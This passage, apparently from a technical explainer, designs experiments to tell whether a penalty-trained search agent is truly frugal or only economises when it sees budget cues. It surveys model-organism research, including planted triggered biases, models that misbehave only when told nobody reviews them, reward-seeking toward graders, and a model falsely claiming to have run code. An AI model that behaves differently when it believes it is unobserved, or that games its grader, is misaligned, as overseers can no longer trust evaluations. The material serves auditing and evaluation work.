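Suppose that early in training, the research agent tries other spellings in 1% of its attempts, so clumsily that ten extra searches raise its accuracy by only 5 points. The penalty for those searches is 0.20, so the strategy lowers reward by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 each time the agent uses it, and training makes it rarer. With practice, the same searches might have raised accuracy by 30 points and outweighed the penalty, but the agent never gets that practice. If it makes eight attempts at each question, the strategy initially appears at least once on 7.7% of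 questions. Once the strategy's frequency falls to 0.1% of attempts, it appears on only 0.8% of questions, and training has few chances to bring it back. For the control agent, even the clumsy version raises reward by 0.05, so training makes it more common.

In the free environment, the penalty-trained agent would then make fewer searches than the control agent, but not out of restraint. Subtracting the control agent's search count doesn't remove this problem, because the penalty caused the ignorance. The note about spellings can reveal it.

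*Learning When Not to Act* warns of this effect but doesn't test it directly. Its experiments do suggest that very large penalties reduce accuracy. The paper's own penalty is smaller on hard questions, and performance was similar across penalty strengths for roughly the first 25 training steps. The method also has the model make at least 2 of its 16 attempts at each question without tools, so training can compare attempts with and without them. On HotpotQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty averaged 1.99 tool calls, compared with 3.49 without it, and its answers were slightly better, so a penalty doesn't have to suppress useful strategies.

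Early incentives can have lasting effects. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for using image tools in the first stage of training but not in the second. It still made about 3 to 5 tool calls per question in the second stage, while a model trained only on accuracy stayed near one. An early penalty might have an equally lasting effect in the other direction, though the study didn't test this.

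Encouraging more calls may not undo the damage. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that tools can help a model learn early in training even if it rarely uses them by the end. But rewarding tool use until every attempt included a call improved accuracy only marginally, and more calls didn't necessarily mean more varied exploration. The company should therefore record which strategies appear during training as well as the number of searches. It should do this for the control agent too, since tool use in *ParaVT* collapsed without any cost penalty.

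An agent that missed a strategy in training may also miss it in a test where nothing is charged. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by varying their samples from a fixed distribution, without building and improving a model of what they are investigating. If so, an agent with unlimited free searches would have more chances to stumble on the strategy but would be unlikely to look for it deliberately.

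To test whether the timing of the penalty matters, the company could train another agent without a penalty until it regularly tries other spellings, then start charging it 0.02 per search. Once this agent and the one penalised from the start had cut their searches by the same amount in the charged environment, the company would compare them in the free one. If the late-penalised agent tried other spellings there without being told, while the early-penalised agent did so only with the note, the early penalty would have kept that agent from discovering the strategy. How little it searched without the note would then be a poor guide to what it would do once it learned of such a strategy.

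## A complete experiment, checked on models with known behaviour

Each test so far rules out one explanation for a low number of searches. To choose among them all, the company has to run the tests together, on the same agents and questions.

### Four kinds of agent, sixteen versions of the test

The company trains four kinds of agent from one starting model: the narrow agent, the varied agent and a control for each, as in the earlier test of surface features. It trains each kind five times with different random seeds (numbers that settle chance details, such as the order of the questions), for a total of 20 agents.

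It then fixes the weights and varies four things in the test:

- whether searches carry a charge
- whether the prompt contains budget text
- whether the prompt tells the agent to make every search that could improve the answer
- whether the prompt contains the note about other spellings

This gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. The charge exists only in the scoring program, so two versions that differ only in the charge look identical to the agent. The company can run one version of each pair in full and the other on a small sample. If the counts in a pair differ by more than chance, something in the set-up is revealing the charge. With 200 questions per version, the eight versions run in full take 20 × 8 × 200 = 32,000 attempts.

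The versions without budget text also use a tool name and layout that no agent saw in training, so that agents can't take a familiar feature as a sign of a budget. If an agent searches more in these versions, the company can undo the changes one at a time to find which ones caused the increase.

### Reading the results

The table gives invented averages for four penalty-trained agents, each a pure case of one explanation, and for a control agent. In the last three columns, searches are free and the prompt has no budget text.

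| Agent | Charged, budget text | Free, no budget text | Instruction added | Note added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable frugality | 8 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| Cue-conditioned economy | 8 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Unable to search more | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unaware of a use for more | 8 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Control agent | 20 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The stable agent makes 19 searches when told to, so it knows how to search more. When given the note, which describes how to use ten more searches, it makes only one more. If the agent understood and believed the note, restraint is the best explanation for its low search count.

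The cue-conditioned agent makes 8 searches with the cues and 18 without them, so its retention ratio is 2/12 = 0.17. The instruction and the note add little because the agent already searches almost as much as the control agent.

The unable agent never makes more than 10 searches, whatever the prompt contains. The last version of the prompt tells it both what to do and how, so ignorance can't explain this. But the agent might be ignoring the added text, so the company would next try brief retraining.

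The unaware agent makes only 12 searches with the instruction alone, because it can't generate other queries. Its result on that test is similar to the unable agent's, and only the note distinguishes the two. The stable, unable and unaware agents all have a retention ratio of 0.92, so that ratio alone can't tell them apart.

If the narrow agent's results resemble the cue-conditioned row and the varied agent's resemble the stable row, variety in training is the likely reason for the difference. But if the varied agent's results resemble the unaware row instead, its high retention ratio is not an improvement. The changing prompts may have slowed its learning, so that it never found the spelling strategy.

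The company also needs to know the accuracy that goes with each search count. If the stable agent's extra searches don't improve its accuracy, the agent may belong in the "unable" row.

### The training run is the unit

In each version, the five agents of one kind make 200 attempts each, or 1,000 in total. All the attempts by one agent share the same weights and any oddities its training run produced, so the 1,000 results are not independent. The company wants to know what a penalty does to a training run, and it has only five runs of each kind.

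Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) give the example of weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each. The ten measurements can't show that male mice have heavier brains, because they come from only one mouse of each sex. Their rule of thumb is "sample size is where you randomise". In their survey of 200 animal studies, only 22% counted the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

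Suppose the averages of runs of the same kind have a standard deviation of 2 searches. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two kinds is

2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.26

The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 2.9 searches, which is 2.31 standard errors (the value for eight degrees of freedom). If the company instead treated the 1,000 attempts as independent, using the earlier standard deviation of 6 between questions, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.5 searches.

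If the narrow agent makes 18 searches and the varied agent makes 9, both calculations show a clear difference. If the varied agent made 16, the wrong calculation would make the difference of 2 look certain, although chance differences between training runs could easily produce it. Increasing the number of questions from 200 to 800 would barely help, because it would lower the standard deviation of the run averages only from 2 to about 1.97. Training ten agents of each kind would narrow the interval to plus or minus 1.9.

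The analysis follows *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which averages the test episodes within each seed and then calculates the uncertainty from the ten seed averages.

Measuring the spread between runs requires training several. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one fine-tuning recipe that differed only in the seed. Their average scores spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. The length of the models' reasoning varied little, from 132 to 152 words. Spending may therefore vary less between runs than accuracy does, though three runs of a different kind of training are weak evidence.

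Using only a few runs can also make the spread look too small. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to agree. On most tasks, seeds beyond the fifth added little precision. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single run for some measurements with little internal variation, but not for a two-point gain from training or a claim that a method is stable across runs.

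### "No significant change" is not stability

Suppose the company wants to show that the varied agent is stable. For each training run, it calculates the rise in searches from the charged version to the free version without budget text. It averages these rises across the penalty-trained runs and subtracts the control agent's average rise. The result is the lost saving, which is how many searches the saving has shrunk by. In the table above, the stable agent loses 1 search of its 12-search saving and the cue-conditioned agent loses 10.

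Comparing each run with itself removes some of the variation, since a run that searches a lot everywhere has a high count in both versions. If run averages have a standard deviation of 2 in each version and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the rises also have a standard deviation of 2. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard deviation of the rises would be about 0.9. The calculations below use 2 to be cautious.

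With five runs of each kind, a lost saving of 2 searches has a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.9. The interval contains zero, so the change is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 4.9 searches, or two fifths of the saving. Calling this agent stable would reward the company for collecting too little data, because training fewer agents widens the interval and makes it more likely to contain zero.

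The error is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost always because a result was not significant. He recommends instead setting a margin before the experiment and testing whether the effect is smaller than that. The company might decide that a lost saving of up to 3 searches, a quarter of the original 12, is too small to matter. An agent then passes if its whole 90% interval lies between −3 and 3, which is equivalent to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

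Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, shown here with invented results.

| Runs of each kind | Lost saving | 90% interval | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.7 | −2.6 to 3.2 | Stable to within the margin |
| 5 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.4 | −0.9 to 4.9 | Undetermined |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.6 to 11.4 | 6.1 to 11.9 | Most of the saving depended on cues |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 2.8 | A real loss, but inside the margin |

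Five runs are few for this purpose. Even if the penalty-trained agent lost none of its saving, it would pass only about 40% of the time. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of runs of each kind:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.64 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 1.28 for an 80% chance that a truly stable agent passes. A margin of 3 searches is 1.5 standard deviations and requires about 8 runs. A margin of 2 searches requires about 18 runs. If the company worries only about agents that search more when searching is free, it can test the upper limit alone. A stable agent would then pass about 70% of the time with five runs.

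Statistics can't determine the margin, and *baymedr*, which describes software for such tests, leaves that choice to experts in the field. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. Patients report feeling slightly better, rather than the same, at a difference of 9 millimetres, so anything smaller can count as no meaningful change. A company concerned only with what it pays for searches could base the margin on its bill. One that relies on the penalty to limit resource gathering would need to ask how much extra gathering it could tolerate, and might want a much smaller margin. Either company has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it could always pick one just wide enough to pass.

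### When the runs disagree

Suppose the five varied agents lose 0, 1, 1, 11 and 12 searches. The average loss is 5, but no agent's loss is close to that. These results suggest that the same training sometimes produced a constant policy and sometimes a conditional one, which is plausible when both earn the same reward. The company should report every run and train more agents so it can estimate how often each policy appears.

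The company could also keep one of the three frugal agents and discard the others. This is a reasonable way to choose an agent, but the company has to retest it on new questions and new surface features, because picking the best of five favours agents that were lucky in the first test. The result would also apply only to that agent, and the next training run might produce a conditional policy again.

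If every run loses about half its saving, the company should check whether the loss is spread evenly over the questions. More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. An agent that goes from 9 searches to 14 with the note, and to 19 with both the note and the instruction, was partly unaware and partly restrained. Assigning it to a single row of the table would lose that information.

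With this many versions, some differences will look significant by chance. The company should name one main comparison in advance, such as the varied agent's lost saving, and use the others to help explain it.

### Planting a known answer

To check that the experiment measures frugality, which narrow intervals don't show, the company needs agents whose behaviour it already knows. Safety researchers call a model deliberately trained to behave in a known way a model organism. The term comes from biology, where the US National Institutes of Health formally recognised it in 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026).

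The company could make two kinds by fine-tuning on records of successful runs:

- The cue organism trains on runs of 8 searches when the prompt has a budget line and 20 when it doesn't.
- The constant organism trains on runs of 8 searches with and without the line.

Someone outside the testing team then tosses a coin ten times to choose ten agents of these two kinds, gives them neutral names and hands them over. The testers run the free versions and label each agent. Guessing would get all ten labels right only once in 1,024 tries. If the testers get all ten right, the company can be 95% confident that their success rate on such organisms is above 74%. The testers mustn't know which cue the company planted, because nobody knows the cue in a real penalty-trained agent. Some cue organisms should therefore respond to the tool's name or the layout of its results instead.

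The set also needs some unmodified models, since testers who expect a hidden behaviour may think they have found one even when there is none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted behaviour to name its hidden goal, and 9% of its answers counted as confessions to a behaviour on their list.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, similarly checked a test of how far a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, one set implying that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the other implying the opposite, and measured the gap between the copies' code. To check this measure, they trained three organisms, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's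 leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each organism's largest gap was for the authority it had been trained to favour.

They also tried the measure on two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. In one, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other, which had taken up the exploits less strongly. Neither model had been trained on examples of attachment to the grader, so they are a closer match for a penalty-trained agent, whose habits also come from reward.

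### Checking the organisms first

A planted behaviour may not appear when it should, may appear on prompts without the trigger, or may come with damage to the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured all three problems in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions when the patient was a woman, young or Asian, and ordinary answers otherwise. The table shows how often the model chose the biased answer with and without the trigger, averaged over several settings of one training method.

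| Planted bias | Before training: with / without trigger | After training: with / without trigger | Required: with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: diagnose rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% / 2.4% | 85.7% / 2.3% | at least 75% / at most 5% |
| Asian: choose a low dose | 25.6% / 24.4% | 64.7% / 26.0% | at least 60% / at most 30% |
| Young: treat aggressively | 29.6% / 22.8% | 62.7% / 33.7% | at least 60% / at most 30% |

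The gender bias appeared almost only with its trigger. The age bias also appeared without its trigger, and only 2 of the 12 settings produced a model that met both requirements. A cue organism for frugality could likewise be partly frugal without its cue, making 14 searches instead of 20 when the budget line is absent. If testers then judged it partly frugal, the error would be in the label. Before the blind test, the company should measure each organism with and without its cue, on prompts like those used to train in the behaviour. The testers should design their own environments, because otherwise the validation would only repeat the company's measurement.

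Wang and colleagues checked for unintended damage by comparing each organism with the original model on general knowledge, chat quality and medical accuracy. They also had a judge model try to tell the two models' written reasoning apart, and tested whether differences in internal activations revealed the bias. Fine-tuning on example answers harmed medical accuracy the most. The age-biased organisms kept 74% of the original accuracy with this method, and 88% when they learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Mixing in ordinary chat data made the reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons.

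Fine-tuning can ruin a test of frugality if it weakens the constant organism's ability to search, because the organism is then an unable agent wrongly labelled "stable". The company should run the earlier competence tests on every organism and discard any that can't make 20 useful searches when told to.

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

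merged weights = (1 − q) × original + q × organism

In one age-biased organism, medical accuracy recovered as q fell. The bias stayed about as strong as q fell from 1 to 0.8, and dropped below the required rate only when q was 0.6 or lower. The company could also use merging to make weaker organisms, to find the weakest dependence on the cue that its testers can detect.

Organisms can also reveal what they were trained on. In Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, 15.2% of 18,584 responses from one group of organisms mentioned a fictional model or company from their training documents, although the prompts didn't. One organism also stopped using its reasoning section properly in nearly half its responses. A developer of these organisms replied that the team had trained them in a format without reasoning, which probably explained that fault, and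 another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. The leaked names are harder to dismiss, and a similar leak would undermine a frugality test, because an organism that mentioned budgets unprompted would let the testers succeed without measuring any spending.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Blind testers may fail because they never happen to produce the cue. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't require the cue. They trained five organisms that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses, and five controls that never misbehaved. None of ten kinds of prompting attack distinguished the organisms from their controls.

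The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, while updating only a small, randomly chosen share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. They express the result as a ratio:

recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction p of the parameters / score after training all of them

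At p = 5%, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. If p was too small, neither model learned anything, and if it was too large, both learned the behaviour and the gap disappeared. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when 3 to 10% of the parameters could change.

The exception was laziness, the behaviour most like frugality. The lazy organism received lists of 8 to 14 simple items and completed only about 25 to 60% of them. It differed most from its control when the researchers trained 10 to 50% of the parameters. In another experiment, they trained all five organisms on all five behaviours, training only 5% of the parameters. Four organisms picked up their own behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but even the lazy organism struggled to learn laziness. The researchers suspect this was because the laziness tasks were lists and the others were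 prose. Stopping a series of searches early might be just as hard to bring out, so the company should try a wide range of parameter fractions and check the method on its own organisms first.

Suppose a penalty-trained agent looks frugal in every free version, but the company suspects it would search at length in some untried setting. The company could fine-tune a small share of the agent's parameters on records of 20-search runs and see how quickly it takes up long searching. It should compare the agent with a constant organism made from the same starting model. The starting model may have searched at length, so any agent made from it could quickly return to that habit. A comparison with an unrelated model would not distinguish this from a hidden policy.

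Kane and colleagues also applied the method to behaviour that nobody had planted. In a large-scale search, other researchers had found prompts that made a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. At 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two. The method's rates of false alarms and misses are still unknown. It also doesn't reveal what triggers a behaviour, so a positive result would be a reason for the company to keep looking for the cue.

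### Planted frugality and learned frugality

A test that works on planted behaviour may fail on behaviour that a penalty produced. Fine-tuning on examples teaches an organism to copy runs of 8 searches, but a penalty rewards any way of getting answers with fewer searches. An agent trained under a penalty may therefore write better queries, give up on hard questions, or respond weakly to several cues at once. The planted contrast between 8 and 20 searches is probably cleaner than anything in a real agent, which would make the blind test too easy.

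The way a behaviour is planted can change the result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, training some on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations showing it. With the best tool, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on the organisms trained on documents, but the tool helped much less with those trained on conversations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared seven training techniques and found that the choice greatly affected how easily tools that read a model's internal activity could reveal the behaviour. More realistic training often made it harder to reveal. Counting searches doesn't involve reading internal activity, so it may depend less on the training technique, but nobody has checked.

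The post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes between organisms that researchers construct directly and natural ones, which come from a plausible change to ordinary training. It recommends making several organisms by independent methods. This suits frugality, because the company can train organisms with the same kind of penalty it wants to study. In the earlier example, charging for searches whether or not a budget line is present favours the constant policy by 0.095 per question, and charging only when the line is present favours the conditional policy by 0.025.

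With grown organisms, the company knows which policy earned more reward but not which one the agent learned, and a reward advantage of 0.025 may be too small to determine that. If the testers call an agent stable when its training favoured the conditional policy, either the test is wrong or the training failed to instil that policy. Planted organisms can help show which. A test that can't sort them correctly is unlikely to be right about the grown ones, but if it sorts them reliably, the company has a reason to doubt the training first.
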